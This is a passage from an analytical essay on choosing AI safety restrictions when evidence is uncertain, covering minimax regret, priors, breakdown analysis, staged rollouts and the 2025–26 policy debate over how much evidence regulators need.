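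A defender of minimax regret can reply that the new option is relevant because it shows that choosing the full restriction might mean missing a much better outcome. That is reasonable, but it lets whoever writes the list of options influence the choice. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that reaches US regulators through public comments, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the range of solutions, from "honest brokers", who broaden it. A regulator who uses minimax regret should be wary of a list written by issue advocates, and could check whether removing each rejected option in turn changes the choice.

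### Whether to use a prior within the bounds

A Bayesian would object that minimax regret ignores how likely the extremes are. If experts agree that an effect near −0.2 is very unlikely, restricting only 75% of cases gives up a quarter of a probable gain. Opocher notes the related criticism that the worst cases in these calculations are often implausible. He suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing the data, using only the possibilities that remain, which would combine the two approaches.

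Status quo records can't rule out any effect within sharp bounds, so two regulators with different priors could study the same billion sessions and still disagree. Manski therefore uses minimax regret where he thinks no prior is credible.

But it would be odd to ignore a belief that nearly everyone shares. A regulator can work out which priors would change the decision. In the two-value version of the illustration, anyone who thinks the chance of +0.6 is above 25% should support full adoption. If sensible estimates run from 50% to 90%, they all support full adoption, and I see no reason to hold back a quarter of cases except to learn from them.

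### Bounds estimated from a sample

So far, the bounds have been known exactly, but in practice an analyst estimates them from a finite sample. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026) derives the minimax-regret rule for a simple case. The analyst has an estimate with normally distributed error and known standard error σ. The true effect may differ by up to k from what the estimate would be without sampling error, for instance because the study covered a different population.

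If k is at most about 1.25 × σ, the best rule is to adopt the policy whenever the estimate is positive, as if k were zero. If k is larger, the best rule is to adopt the policy with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the estimate rises from −k\* to +k\*. The cutoff k\* is slightly smaller than k when σ is small and much smaller when σ is large.

The range from −0.2 to +0.6 corresponds to an estimate of 0.2 and a k of 0.4. The formula then gives these results.

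| Standard error | Probability of restricting, or share of cases restricted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 81% |
| 0.3 or more | 100% |

A noisier estimate leads, perhaps surprisingly, to a bolder choice because the rule minimises average regret over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. When estimates are noisy, the decision already varies by chance from one sample to another, so there is less need to randomise on purpose. Opocher stresses that a guarantee about average regret applies to the method and not to the recommendation from one particular sample. It may therefore offer little reassurance to a regulator with a single noisy estimate.

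Qiu and Stoye apply the rule to a stricter eligibility threshold for educational subsidies in Colombia. They use data on the subsidy's effect at the existing threshold, and a smoothness limit to extend that effect to students further above, who would lose the subsidy. They estimate that raising the threshold would lose about $6,350 per affected student. For five of nine combinations of threshold and smoothness limit, the rule keeps the existing threshold. With the largest increase and the loosest limit, the effect of raising the threshold could be anywhere from about −$18,600 to +$5,900 per affected student, and the rule raises it with 24% probability. Qiu and Stoye admit that they chose the smoothness limits ad hoc. They also say that exact solutions exist for only a short list of problems, so a regulator with a more complicated case would need numerical methods that researchers are still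 developing.

### Breakdown analysis

Breakdown analysis starts from a conclusion, such as "the average effect is positive", and looks for the weakest assumption that still supports it, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a limit such as k in advance. Masten and Poirier (2017) take this approach in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* and trace the idea to a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Manski.

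Suppose a block prevents harm worth 0.5 per case on the services it covers and costs 0.2 in lost usefulness. For each unit of harm prevented, s units reappear elsewhere. The effect is

0.5 × (1 − s) − 0.2,

which is positive as long as s is below 0.6. The breakdown point is therefore 0.6. A legislator doesn't need to know s, only whether it is likely to be above or below that figure. The limit of 3.9 percentage points in the Stack Exchange example was also a breakdown point.

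*Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) defines the breakdown point for any minimum effect, not only zero. If the legislator wants a gain of at least 0.1 to justify a new law, s must be no more than 0.4.

When two assumptions are in doubt, the breakdown point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call the breakdown frontier. If the cost is also uncertain, the block is worthwhile at a cost of up to 0.4 when s is 0.2, but only up to 0.1 when s is 0.8. People who disagree about s and the cost still agree about the decision if their estimates fall on the same side of the curve.

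Data can sometimes show that an assumption is too strong. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) combines this limit with the one from breakdown analysis. If a pilot shows that s is at least 0.3, it rules out the assumption that s is at most 0.2, but the assumption that s is at most 0.5 remains possible and still supports the block. Breakdown analysis cannot establish whether 0.5 is realistic, so the legislator also needs evidence about where blocked users go.

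### How a staged rollout narrows the bounds

The most direct way to get such evidence is to introduce the restriction in stages and choose at random who gets it first. Suppose the developer of the chatbot with 2 harms per 1,000 sessions randomly assigns 100,000 sessions to a new restriction and another 100,000 to the status quo. If sessions don't affect one another, the difference in harm rates estimates the effect to within about ±0.4 per 1,000, whereas the no-assumption bounds were 1,000 per 1,000 wide.

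If sessions affect one another, the developer can vary the share of restricted users between regions, say 10% in some, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. Comparing the regions would show whether the effect per restricted user changes as that share grows. Extending the result to 100% would still require an assumption, but a much weaker one than before.

Diversified treatment produces this evidence as a by-product. Manski proposes adaptive diversification, in which a planner who faces a new group of people each period reapplies minimax regret with bounds updated from the previous groups. People in the first period don't have to accept a worse expected outcome for the sake of later groups, because the 75% share already minimises maximum regret for them. Manski and a co-author have suggested this approach for tuberculosis testing and treatment in public clinics.

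Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, divide an estimated range into a part that more observational data might remove and a part that, with high probability, it cannot. Suppose sampling error leaves the lower bound somewhere between −0.25 and −0.15 and the upper bound between +0.55 and +0.65. The true range would then include everything from −0.15 to +0.55, so more of the same records will almost certainly not show whether the effect is positive or negative, and the regulator needs a trial or new kinds of data. If the lower bound were instead between −0.05 and +0.03, more records might be enough.

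### When waiting costs more than it is worth

A pilot delays the restriction for everyone outside it. To weigh this delay against what the regulator learns from the pilot, suppose the effect per case is −0.2 or +0.6 with equal probability, and a partial rollout reveals which after one quarter. The regulator then restricts everyone if the effect is +0.6 and no one if it is −0.2, for an expected welfare of 0.3.

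| Plan | Expected welfare in the first quarter | Expected welfare in each later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict everyone and never reconsider | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Restrict 10% first, then decide | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Restrict 90% first, then decide | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The small pilot loses 0.18 in the first quarter and gains 0.1 in each later one, so it produces a net gain only if the restriction would matter for at least three quarters. Applying the restriction to all but a random 10% provides about as much information and produces a net gain from the second quarter. When a restriction looks promising, it is therefore better to start with a large rollout and a small comparison group than with a small pilot.

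The advantage of a verification rule for AI models may last only the 4 to 7 months it takes open-weight models to catch up. Over two quarters, the small pilot yields 0.32, immediate adoption 0.4 and the large rollout 0.48. A year of study would be useless in that case, because the advantage would be gone before the study ended.

Waiting for a pilot also has no value if the result couldn't change the decision, as when the bounds already exclude zero. A pilot is also poorly suited to studying very rare disasters, because the restricted group and the comparison group would probably both have none.

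### The 2025–26 debate over evidence standards

Policymakers have argued about the same trade-off in less mathematical terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

Some people want strong evidence before governments act. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious argues that rules based on speculative harms can entrench assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risks. He would rather invest in spotting harm early and intervening quickly.

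A high standard of evidence leads to the same choices as maximin if it requires the bounds to exclude harm from the restriction. Status quo records alone can never meet that standard for an untested restriction, so a government that waits for them to do so will keep the status quo permanently, with a maximum regret of 0.6 in the illustration. Early detection is a better answer, but it works only for harms that are visible and still reversible.

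Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence makes regulators neglect harms that are new or hard to measure, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They think thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reporting. They answer the objection that this would burden developers by arguing that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts.

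Others have since made similar requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks policymakers to generate evidence by setting up reporting from leading developers. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standardised and independently verified system to track AI's harms.

Better reporting would show how much harm there is to prevent, which puts an upper bound on a restriction's benefit. But reports from systems without the restriction are still status quo data. Trying a restriction on some users and comparing them with others would narrow the rest of the range, but none of the 15 goals requires this. A regulator could add a process rule requiring developers to introduce major safeguard changes in stages and report the results for users with and without each change.

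*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and comparisons with the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It also warns that early opportunities to make policy are important. Modelling and history can justify assumptions that narrow the bounds on a restriction's effect before anyone has tried it. Those assumptions are easier to dispute than a trial, so any conclusion that rests on them should be reported with a breakdown point.

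Another proposal, from Observer's opinion piece *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), is that companies keep developing new models but test them thoroughly before wide release, much as drug companies test medicines. During the wait, the burden would fall on people who could have benefited from the model instead of those it might have harmed. Testing a model before release would not show how users respond to a restriction on it, though a gradual release could.

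Acting early is less risky if a government can easily reverse its decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, warn that governments make later regulation harder when they accumulate quick fixes, such as the US government's short-lived restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 and its reported pressure on OpenAI to limit its next model. The June restrictions were easy to reverse, but they provided little evidence about what a lasting restriction would do, because they ended so soon and had no planned comparison group.
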